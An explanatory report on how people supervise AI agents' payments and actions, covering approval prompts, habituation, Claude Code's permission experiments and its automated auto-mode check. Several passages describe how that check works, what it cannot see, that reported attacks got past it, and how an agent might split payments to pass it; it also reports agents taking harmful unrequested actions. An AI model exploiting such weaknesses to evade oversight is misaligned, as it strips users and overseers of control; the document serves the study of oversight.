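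Volunteers who saw the fullest prompt also approved fewer harmless requests, 103 of 120 against 110 with the plain prompt. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it could matter a great deal when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 payment requests are harmful, and people respond as they did in the study. With the fullest prompt, users would stop about three more harmful payments than with the plain one, but they would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones and spend nearly five more hours deciding. Ignoring the extra time, the fullest prompt would be worthwhile only if a harmful payment cost more than about 19 times as much as a wrongly refused one.

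That is often true of a payment to a fraudster but rarely of a $14 price rise. Long prompts make sense for large or irreversible payments, and shorter ones for the rest. The estimate may also overstate how well both prompts work, because half the requests in the study were unsafe, and people tend to pay less attention when prompts are nearly always harmless.

Hossain and colleagues also tested letting the software that traces each file's history block actions without involving a person. With one agent, based on a small open model, this reduced completed unsafe actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks. The agent also finished slightly fewer harmless tasks, 100 out of 120 instead of 104. These results are consistent with the case for setting limits in advance.

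But the same software supplies the facts for the consequence view, and in a separate test with 120 violations, it reported six as uncertain and missed seven. A user who relied on the summary would have had little chance of catching those seven. The prompt should therefore say when information is missing. If the agent can't find a provider's refund terms, the table should contain "Refund terms: not found" rather than a blank or no row.

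### Faster checks and false confidence

A clearer prompt can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers from a web-browsing agent. Half the answers were wrong. Each participant used an existing interface that listed the agent's steps and a new one that added the task's requirements, the agent's assumptions and links to the evidence.

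When participants correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 seconds with the old one. Accuracy hardly changed. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1%) with the new interface and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the old one. When they missed an error, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new interface, up from 3.6 with the old one.

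The study was small, so these figures are uncertain, but the green ticks in the new interface may explain the false confidence. The interface put a tick next to each requirement the agent had assessed as met, even if that assessment was wrong. One participant said the ticks made the system seem completely certain.

Hossain and colleagues' consequence view showed no verdict, and volunteers' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with it than with the log. The lack of a verdict may explain why the two studies differ, though neither tested this directly. Until someone does, a change view should avoid ticks and labels such as "verified" for anything that only the agent has checked. It can instead show "Arrives Thursday, according to Provider B", which gives the user the same information and its source.

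Participants in the earlier studies also found long records of the agent's work tiring to read, and many wanted an overview with details on request. The model prompt does this by putting the full route and the other quotes behind a link.

### Readable signing in crypto wallets

Cryptocurrency wallets have a more basic problem, because the transaction itself may be unreadable. A blockchain program receives instructions as function names, addresses and whole numbers. One UNI token, for example, appears as a 1 followed by 18 zeros. If a wallet can't translate this data, the user has to approve it without knowing what it does, which is called blind signing. In the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, the people who approved the transaction could not read what they were signing.

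ERC-7730 is a proposed standard for translating these transactions. Castillo, Rein and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7730*, define a file called a descriptor, which explains what the data in a transaction means. It works in four steps:

1. The developer of a blockchain program writes a descriptor that gives the program's address and a plain label for each part of its instructions.
2. The developer submits it to a public registry.
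3. When a user is about to sign, the wallet finds the descriptor that matches the program and network.
4. The wallet uses the descriptor to turn the data into labelled amounts, names and dates.

A prompt can state the trade in a single sentence, such as "Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH". WETH is a token that represents ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The example in *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, a developer guide, also shows the recipient and the expiry time.

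A false descriptor could make a theft look like an ordinary trade. The registry's maintainers screen submissions, but according to the guide, inclusion isn't an audit or endorsement. Auditors can publish signed statements that a descriptor is accurate, and each wallet decides which auditors to trust. Ledger's *The Evolution of Clear Signing* (2026) explains that users need both a readable description and a screen that malware can't alter. Ledger, which started the standard, sells devices with such screens.

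Readable signing is only part of a change view. The sentence about 0.42 WETH doesn't show that the user approved a minimum of 0.45 an hour ago, or whether either figure is a fair price. The example also has no line for the network fee. But the standard makes a change view easier to build. It labels each value, so a wallet could store the minimum the user approved and compare it with the new one.

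### Transaction simulation

Many wallets also run a simulation, a trial of the transaction that doesn't move any money. MetaMask's *What are transaction simulations?* explains that the wallet uses the trial to predict how the user's balances will change, and that the feature is on by default. Rabby, another wallet, shows which tokens will leave the account and which the user can expect to receive.

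A simulation can reveal effects that a description leaves out, but the user may receive less than it predicts. A prompt should therefore show the predicted amount beside the minimum return, for example "Expected: 0.43 WETH. Guaranteed minimum: 0.42 WETH."

The user also has to trust the service that runs the simulation. *Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a hypothetical attack in which a compromised service shows a 50,000 USDC donation to charity while the real transaction empties the donor's account. Signing on a separate device wouldn't protect a donor who relied on the false preview.

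### How widely wallets use readable signing

The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports the network, now hosts the registry. According to *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026), it launched readable signing in May 2026 as a joint project with wallet developers and security firms. *Ethereum's Clear Signal* (Peaster, 2026) reports that more than 40 blockchain services, including Aave and Uniswap, had published descriptors by then, and that Ledger's wallets could already use them. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* also lists working versions for the Trezor and Ambire wallets.

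Coverage is still far from complete. The standard was still a draft in November 2026, and Sourcify, which helps develop it, has asked wallet makers what is holding them back. A contributor to *EIP-7730*, the standard's discussion thread, expects blind signing to remain extremely common for many years, until descriptors cover almost every program people use. According to *Clear sign your Earn smart contracts*, Ledger won't approve an app that offers returns on cryptocurrency if it asks users to sign even one unreadable transaction.

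Similarly, if the wallet can't translate a new route's transaction, the agent could look for another route before asking the user to approve something they can't read.

### Do readable prompts help?

Qin and Duan tested their own readable prompt on experienced wallet users. One group saw a copy of MetaMask's ordinary signing screen, and the other saw the same screen with a plain-language explanation and a coloured label for low, medium or high risk. Correct decisions rose from 67.9% to 84.2%. The share of people who signed a request for unlimited access to their tokens fell from 36.5% to 9.8%, and the share who signed a phishing request fell from 32.7% to 17.7%. The paper reports 128 participants, but these percentages and the accompanying test match a sample of only 103.

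The readable prompt made people more cautious, but they also signed more of the harmless requests: 86.3% instead of 61.5% for a website login, and 92.2% instead of 57.7% for creating a digital collectible.

Part of the improvement may have come from the risk labels rather than the explanations. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the participant rejected a high-risk request or signed a low-risk one, so someone who just followed accurate labels would have scored well. Participants also mentioned the labels more often than any other feature. The study can't show how well people would do with a plain explanation alone, or with a wrong label.

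The result for trades is less encouraging. The share of people who signed a request to swap tokens or move them to another blockchain fell from 73.1% to 51.0%. The researchers classed these requests as medium risk, and several participants complained that this rating gave them no reason for concern that they could check. For a changed payment, a prompt that said "You can no longer cancel after sending" would give them such a reason.

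## Do people review the prompts they approve?

Even a good change view protects only the users who read it. People tend to pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it (habituation), and someone whose agent pays bills every day could see the same kind of prompt hundreds of times a year. A large 2026 experiment measured how much people miss in coding, where agents already ask for permission many times a day.

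### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In its manual mode, it asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

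Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check that reviews an agent's actions in place of the user. The check blocked 937 of them (89%), and its success rate did not change with session length.

The testers would have added little protection beyond the check. They refused only six of the 116 commands that it let through, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. A second reviewer is most useful for commands that the check misses, although the ones missed here may have been harder to recognise.

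### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. People approving payments from their own bank accounts have more reason to check. A price is also easier to read than a computer command, which even a professional may need time to understand.

The testers may also have looked more careful than ordinary users because they knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous. By contrast, a network fee of $31 doesn't look wrong unless the user remembers that it used to be $4 or the prompt shows the earlier fee.

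The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different testers, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's position was random. If it wasn't, habituation may explain only part of the fall.

Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check. It published the experiment in the article that announced the check as the new default for most plans, and it has a commercial interest in agents that can work for hours without interruption. The counts may still be right, but Anthropic chose which commands to test. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a weaker result, with the check missing 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The post says that switching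 to the check is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. In both articles, Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes systems.

The company also compared the two modes in real use by having a language model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, the agent did something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

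### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, up from the 93% it gave in an earlier post. The increase doesn't necessarily mean people have become less careful, since the agent's requests may have improved over the same period.

A high approval rate is partly justified, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests. Someone who approves 97% refuses three times as many as necessary, but may still approve the harmful ones.

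Suppose users approve 97% of 10,000 requests, 100 of which are harmful, and catch only 13.6% of the harmful ones. Of the 300 requests they refuse, about 14 are harmful and 286 are harmless, though users may have had good reasons to refuse some of the harmless ones, such as wanting the agent to try a different approach. Users who caught all 100 harmful requests and refused 200 others would have the same approval rate, so the experiment is much better evidence of inattention.

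Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may reject a plan simply because they would do the job differently, so this rate doesn't show that they would notice one dangerous step in a long plan.

### Turning the prompts off

Many people deal with frequent prompts by getting rid of them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have either turned off all permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

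*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) documents some of the consequences in a study of agents that damaged or leaked people's files. The researchers collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The researchers labelled 100 by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and reviewed its work.

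Inadequate user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports (36%). In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had chosen a setting nicknamed "YOLO mode" that allows every action. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. Some reports fell into both groups.

In most of these 105 cases there was no prompt to read, so they don't show someone glancing at a prompt and approving it by mistake. Where there was a prompt, reading it carefully might not have helped. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. This is much like blind signing in a cryptocurrency wallet.

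The 36% doesn't measure how often human review fails, because people post about disasters but have little reason to post about a bad command they refused. Many reports also had several causes. The agent's own mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the software around it to 218.

An owner who tires of payment prompts could do something similar by raising the agent's spending limit until the prompts stop. A separate maximum that the agent can't exceed would still limit the loss.

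### How practitioners say they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. In the survey, 107 people answered questions about permission requests and could choose more than one answer.

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
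| They approve requests by default | 20.6% |
| They check more carefully if the agent wants to write, delete or gain more privileges | 76.6% |
| They check more carefully if the request is unexpected | 63.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

The interviews suggest that people review some prompts more carefully than others. One participant looked much more closely at an agent's requests to change something than at its requests to read something. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. A third complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent. One participant described generating code without reading any of it because it was due in three hours.

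This is a sensible way to use limited attention if dangerous requests look different from routine ones. But a prompt for a changed payment may have the same payee and layout as earlier prompts, so it looks routine even if the fee has risen to eight times what it was.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also oversaw agents by setting limits in advance, planning work with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the results. Someone who clicks through prompts may therefore still catch a mistake later, which helps when the mistake is in code that is easy to restore, but not when it is a payment that can't be reversed.

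People may also overestimate how carefully they review. Nearly half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they read requests carefully, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. The gap is large, although these were different people in different situations, and someone can read a command carefully without understanding it.

In the laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't catch. Participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39%), although the instructions had warned them that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't find and fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out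 of five.

The time participants spent was a better guide to whether they had fixed the hidden defect than their confidence was. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Part of this difference is the time it takes to fix a defect. Still, a payment service that wants to know whether someone has reviewed a prompt would probably learn more from how long they looked at it than from asking if they were sure.

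### Older studies of prompts and warnings

Researchers found similar problems long before AI agents existed. Hossain and colleagues, whose own study compared four approval prompts, summarise three of the main findings:

- Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought if they look like familiar boilerplate.
- Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few people paid attention to, or understood, the permissions that Android phones listed when they installed an app.
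- Akhawe and Felt (2013), in a large field study of web browsers, found that the effectiveness of security warnings depends strongly on their design.

The first two findings suggest that the Claude Code results aren't specific to programmers or to AI. The browser study is a reason not to treat 13.6% as a fixed limit on human attention. That figure measures how people responded to one kind of prompt in one setting, and a different prompt might do much better or worse.

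A payment prompt should also have an advantage over the old app permissions. The permissions described what an app might do later, while a change view describes one payment about to leave the user's account. But the prompt shares the weakness of the consent dialogs if every change, from a $1 fee to a new payee, appears in the same box with the same "Confirm" button.

### Agents that shop and pay

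There is little evidence on how people supervise agents that handle money. In the closest study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people in the US, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, such as handling emails and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the tasks it had been given, and seven went beyond them. Two of those seven were unrequested purchases, $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

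One group had to approve or deny every action. For a second group, an automated check allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money, and were then asked only where their rules required it.

| Unrequested action | Approved when asked about everything | Approved after an automated check | Approved under the user's own "ask" rules |
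|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| All seven actions | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

People in the first group refused 60% of the unrequested actions, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. The prompts were in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants had good reason to stay alert. They also made only 18 decisions, each taking about eight seconds. People may do much worse when nearly every request is harmless, as with real payments.

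The group that saw the most prompts approved the smallest share of the unrequested actions, the opposite of what habituation alone would predict. But 18 prompts may be too few for habituation to develop. The third group's figures also leave out actions its members had already allowed or blocked by rule, so they aren't directly comparable with the other groups' figures, and Yan can't say why the third group approved more.

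An approval in this study wasn't necessarily a mistake, as some participants may have thought $12 for travel insurance was a good idea, especially since the money wasn't real. But some approvals conflicted with what people had said they wanted. In 56 cases, someone in the third group had to decide on an action after saying, before the simulation, that the agent should never take it. They approved it in 24 of those cases. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details, and others may not have thought about it for long.

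People want to be asked about spending. In the third group, 31 of 35 chose "ask" for that category. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) found much the same in *Preference Is Not Permission*, in which 15 people, including two of the study's authors, judged how far a shopping agent should go in various situations. About half the answers were "confirm first". Even when the item suited the shopper, could be returned and had a normal price, 33 of 63 answers were "confirm first" and 26 were "buy automatically". These answers show how often people want a prompt, but not whether they would read it.

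A third study, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), tested whether people can protect themselves from manipulative websites by supervising an agent. Its 22 participants did some tasks on mock shopping, video and social media sites by themselves. For other tasks, they watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator and could stop it if they disagreed with what it was doing.

On one site, which slipped an extra item into the shopping cart, 70% of participants avoided buying it when working alone and 100% did when supervising the agent. But Operator had also avoided this trap without supervision in an earlier part of the study, so the agent, rather than the supervision, may explain the better result. Supervision helped much less when a site disguised important information. Only 20% of participants handled that correctly alone and 33% did when supervising. Each percentage is based on about a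 dozen people or fewer. Participants who supervised the agent also tended to focus on the path it had chosen and were less aware of the manipulation around it.

None of these three studies put participants' own money at risk or followed participants through months of mostly harmless payments. None tested whether people notice that a fee, price or route has changed since they approved it.

### The $27 fee rise again

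The earlier example of a network fee that rose from $4 to $31 assumed an 80% chance that the user would notice the change. If that chance is instead 13.6%, and the chance of a rejection is still 40%, the question is worth

0.4 × 0.136 × $27 = $1.47

which is slightly less than the $1.50 it costs, so the question no longer pays. Carrying a figure from coding over to payments is only an illustration, but it shows how much depends on whether people read the prompt.

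| Chance that the user notices | Where the figure comes from | Value of asking | After the $1.50 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | The original assumption | $8.64 | $7.14 |
| 60% | Unrequested actions refused in Yan's first group | $6.48 | $4.98 |
| 17% | Anthropic's testers early in a session | $1.84 | $0.34 |
| 13.6% | All of Anthropic's testers | $1.47 | −$0.03 |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | $0.54 | −$0.96 |

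Asking the user about this fee is worthwhile only if they have at least a 13.9% chance of noticing the change. One study found a rate above that and the other found a rate below it, so we can't tell from them whether asking is worthwhile for payments.

These figures leave out the good deals that users refuse by mistake. In Yan's first group, participants blocked about 6% of the actions their tasks required. If the same share of users refused a transfer worth $50 to them, asking would lose another $1.80 on average (0.6 × 0.06 × $50). Asking would still be worth $3.18 if 60% of users noticed the change, but it would not be worthwhile if only 17% did.

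A negative result is a reason to hold the payment or ask a clearer question rather than accept the $31 fee. Holding matters more when the possible loss is large. The $5,000 invoice had a 5% chance of being fraudulent, so a user who spots 80% of frauds would lose an average of $50 to missed fraud. A user who spots only 13.6% would lose an average of 0.05 × 0.864 × $5,000 = $216.

Inattention also distorts what an agent can learn from past answers. Suppose 40% of users would reject the higher fee if they noticed it, but only 13.6% notice. About 5% will then refuse. If the agent took this as the true rate of objection, it would value the question at only about $1.18, even assuming that 80% of users read the prompt, and it would stop asking. Salerno and colleagues similarly warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat them as a stable preference.

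Unnecessary questions may therefore cost more than the $1.50 in the formula. Suppose that 50 trivial prompts reduce a reviewer's chance of spotting a bad request from 17% to 5%, as the experiment suggests they might. A later question about the suspicious invoice would then prevent an average loss of $12.50 instead of $42.50. Spread over the 50 prompts, that $30 difference adds 60 cents to the cost of each.

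## What makes people look before they approve?

The simplest way to get people to read prompts is to show them fewer. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2014 experiment that varied how often people saw a dialog before its message changed. Showing it more often cut the share who noticed the change at once to about a third.

If an agent requests approval for fewer actions, something else has to check the rest. Auto mode, the automated check that outperformed Anthropic's 1,053 testers, is a well-documented example. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it would extend auto mode to most of its other Claude apps.

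### Ask less often

Auto mode lets harmless actions through and stops the rest in stages:

1. The agent can read files and edit its own project without a check, because reading changes nothing and the user can undo the edits.
2. For most other actions, a language model gives a quick yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the answer is no, the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning step by step.
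4. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually. If no user is present, the session ends.

The check aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. It is designed never to approve some of these actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

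The second look removes most false alarms, but it also lets more real oversteps through. In Anthropic's tests, adding it to the quick answer reduced the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real oversteps missed from 6.6% to 17%.

Suppose a payment check had the same error rates, and 10 out of 10,000 payments were harmful. The check would stop about eight harmful payments and 40 harmless ones. If it referred these to the user, they would see about 48 prompts instead of 10,000. About one in six prompts would involve a harmful payment, instead of one in 1,000, so they would be worth reading carefully.

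Auto mode also did better than manual approval in Anthropic's comparison of real sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those under manual approval. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a 10-point scale, where a 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

But these percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, auto mode would have about seven harmful sessions per 10,000, compared with about six for manual mode.

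### What an automated check can miss in a payment

A payment can be within the user's limits and still be a poor deal. With the Chicago owner's $5,600 limit, for example, the agent could pay $5,599 when another provider would have charged $5,581. A check only for unauthorised or dangerous actions would not flag this payment.

Auto mode's design would make the problem worse. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the data its tools return. Anthropic left these out to prevent the agent or malicious text on a web page from influencing the model's approvals. But providers' quotes are also tool data, so the model couldn't compare the two offers. Ordinary code would have to compare them, using all the quotes and a reference price.

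The check can also mistake an old approval for a new one, so a user's approval of a $4 fee could end up covering a $31 fee. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly counted it as approved by the user, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier.

Letting the agent try again after a block is also riskier when money is involved, because it might switch sellers or split the payment until a payment passes the check. One block is probably reason enough for the agent to go back to the user.

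An automated check doesn't get tired, but attackers can look for its weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the check in response. The check then missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%, though it also began to miss about 2% of the attacks it had previously caught.

Users can also weaken checks by writing rules that skip them. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let certain commands run without their approval, and most of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything. Claude Code's auto mode ignores such broad rules while it is on. A wallet could similarly suspend an "always allow this supplier" rule if the supplier's bank details changed.

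### Change how the prompt looks

People start to tune out a warning almost immediately. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. It fell less when the warning's appearance kept changing.

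Vance and colleagues tested whether this affects what people do. For three weeks, 102 students chose and reviewed apps on their own phones, using an app store the researchers had built. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app whose list included one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card.

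At first, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warnings varied in colour, symbols or animation rejected 76%. They saw an average of fewer than five warnings per weekday, so people can stop paying attention even when prompts aren't constant. In a related experiment with brain scans and eye tracking, attention partly recovered overnight, which is another reason to ask for approval less often.

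The changing design slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and three weeks is short compared with years of paying bills. More than a third of the warnings were for risky apps, which probably kept students more alert than a stream of ordinary payments would. Nothing bad happened to students who accepted a risky app, so some may have decided that the warnings didn't matter.

Varying a prompt's design takes users almost no extra time, so it could suit those they see every day. But the figures should stay in the same place, because moving them would make the old and new terms harder to compare. Constant changes might also help fraudsters, since users would be less likely to notice that a fake prompt looked unfamiliar.

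### Make people handle the figure that changed

Highlighting the important figure may not be enough. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) paid 872 people to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. At first, one line of text showed only how many dialogs they had answered. Halfway through, it changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The table shows how many people followed the instruction the first time it appeared.

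| Design | Noticed at once |
|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 14% |
| The line in yellow on black | 15% |
| An animated highlight and a short wait | 59% |
| Swiping the mouse across the line | 58% |
| Retyping the line | 74% |

People answered the ordinary dialogs faster and so saw more of them, but this doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers changed the line after 22 ordinary dialogs, about as many as people saw with the slower designs, only 13% noticed.

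Retyping also helped in a more realistic test. People who wanted to play an online game saw what looked like a request from their computer to install software. With an ordinary dialog, 63% installed it when the publisher was listed as "Microsoft" and 61% when it was listed as "Miicr0s0ft". When people had to retype the publisher's name first, 60% still installed the software from "Microsoft", but only 32% installed it from "Miicr0s0ft".

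Of the 31 people who retyped the fake name and installed the software anyway, 23 could identify the name afterwards, so they had noticed it but carried on. In early trials, people who did this often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Similarly, someone who retypes a $31 fee may still assume the agent has checked it.

Having users retype a fee can be worth the extra effort when enough money is at stake. In the example of the fee that rose by $27, asking roughly breaks even if 14% of users notice the change. If retyping the fee raises that share to 74% but doubles the cost of asking to $3, asking is worth $7.99 before costs and $4.99 after. On these assumptions, retyping is worthwhile for any rise above about $10.

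People get faster with practice. The first swipe took a median of 37 seconds, but later ones took less than five. Some of the speedup comes from learning how the control works, but with enough repetition people might also retype an amount without thinking. An agent that can operate the user's keyboard could enter the amount itself, so the prompt has to appear somewhere the agent can't control.

### Ask for a decision before giving advice

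People can also make mistakes because they trust the agent's recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

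When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to replace, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time. With the three designs meant to make people think, this fell to 48%, and correct choices rose from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI advice got the same questions right 49% of the time, so the designs undid only part of the harm. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, the designs made no significant difference to accuracy.

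People relied less on wrong advice with the designs they found harder and liked less, so a payment service might be tempted to remove the designs that work best. When the AI was wrong, the designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental tasks get better at choosing both the ingredient to remove and its replacement, but others clearly improved only at choosing which ingredient to remove.

For a changed payment, the agent could list the options without preselecting one and reveal its recommendation only if the user asks. It could also ask for a limit before showing the new price, with a prompt such as "The fee has gone up. What is the most you would pay to send this today?" If the user enters $20 and the fee is $31, the agent waits. The agent can also use this limit later, so it may not need to ask again. Nobody in the experiment was spending money, so a payment service would need to test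 this.

### Check against an outside fact

The previous remedies all depend on the user spotting the problem in the prompt, but a check against an independent source can find it for them. In the UK, when someone sets up a payment to a new payee, a service called Confirmation of Payee compares the name they enter with the name on the account. According to UK Finance's *Changing the name of the game*, the payer then sees one of four results: a match, a close match, no match, or a message that the check is unavailable.

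The check seems to work well against honest mistakes. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022), the value of payments sent to the wrong account fell by 35% in the first full year after the six largest banking groups introduced the check. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

The effect on fraud was smaller and didn't last. The regulator looked at scams that persuade people to send money, counting only the types a name check might catch. It estimated how much these had fallen since the third quarter of 2020 at firms with the check, relative to firms without it.

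| Up to | Effect on value | Effect on number |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2021 | −10% | −35% |
| Fourth quarter of 2021 | −17% | −43% |
| First quarter of 2022 | −16% | −21% |
| Second quarter of 2022 | None discernible | None discernible |

Even the early figures may overstate the benefit, because some fraudsters moved to firms without the check. Those firms handled less than 5% of instant transfers but received 15 to 20% of these scams by value.

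Other fraudsters told victims that a new "safe account" couldn't produce a match yet, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's first assessment of the service, *Confirmation of Payee* (2021). Some used accounts that did match, which made the payment look more trustworthy. Firms and consumer groups also blamed confusing messages and "click fatigue", according to the regulator's response to their comments, also titled *Confirmation of Payee* (2021). In a Lloyds Bank survey of more than 2,000 people, only 24% said they would recognise "no match" as a possible sign of a scam (LBC's *Some people ‘ignoring crucial name-check warnings when making bank transfers’*).

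The check now covers more than 99% of these transfers, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*, so fraudsters have fewer unchecked transfers to exploit. Even so, UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, reports that this kind of fraud rose by 19% in 2025. That figure is hard to interpret because Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which dated each case by the payment instead of by when the bank closed the case, found a decrease. The study evaluated the effects of refund rules and published fraud data but not name checks, so it doesn't show whether name checks still reduce fraud.

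Name checks suit agents well. They run in the background, so they work for small payments as well as large ones, and an agent's software can treat "no match" as a reason to stop, however often it occurs. But a victim who believes the fraudster could still tell the agent to go ahead. Name checks also don't verify the price, which has to be compared with a reference price from an outside source.

### Add a second approver or a delay

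A second approver helps if both people check the payment. If each has a 60% chance of noticing a bad payment and they judge independently, the chance that at least one notices is 84%. If each has a 13.6% chance, it is 25%. A second approver also increases wrong refusals. If each person refuses 6% of good payments, together they refuse about 12%.

The second person may assume that the first has already checked, so it is better to give them different jobs. In the Chicago firm, the owner could check the price while the bookkeeper phones the supplier on a known number to confirm the bank details. A second AI agent would be a weaker check than a second person, especially if both agents run on the same language model, because they might make the same mistake. Busy firms can also defeat the rule by sharing a password.

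Waiting periods of a few seconds work differently from those of several hours. A few seconds may give someone time to read a prompt, but adding more doesn't necessarily help. When Bravo-Lillo and colleagues doubled a delay from 5 to 10 seconds, approvals of a risky request fell from 27% to 19%, but approvals of a harmless one also fell, from 36% to 24%. The groups were small, but the extra wait seems to have made people less likely to approve either request.

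A delay of several hours gives people time to find out something new. A supplier can reply, or someone under pressure from a fraudster can talk to a friend. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, some of the organisations that commented on Confirmation of Payee made an untested suggestion to delay payments after a "no match". One thought this would be particularly useful for large sums.

If a quote lasts only thirty minutes, the approved price will expire during a long delay, before the money leaves. The agent could instead ask the user to approve the payee, the amount to deliver and a maximum total, then wait until the next morning and request a fresh quote. It would need to ask again only if the new total was above the maximum. A delay doesn't suit a trade that has to happen quickly, and users who often need to pay in a hurry may turn it off.

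### Small payments and large ones

Extra steps take little time if they are rare. Suppose a firm's agent makes 1,000 payments a year, and only 10 are above $5,000. Adding 10 seconds to every payment would take nearly three hours a year, but adding them only to those 10 would take less than two minutes. The step would also stay unfamiliar, so people would be less likely to do it automatically.

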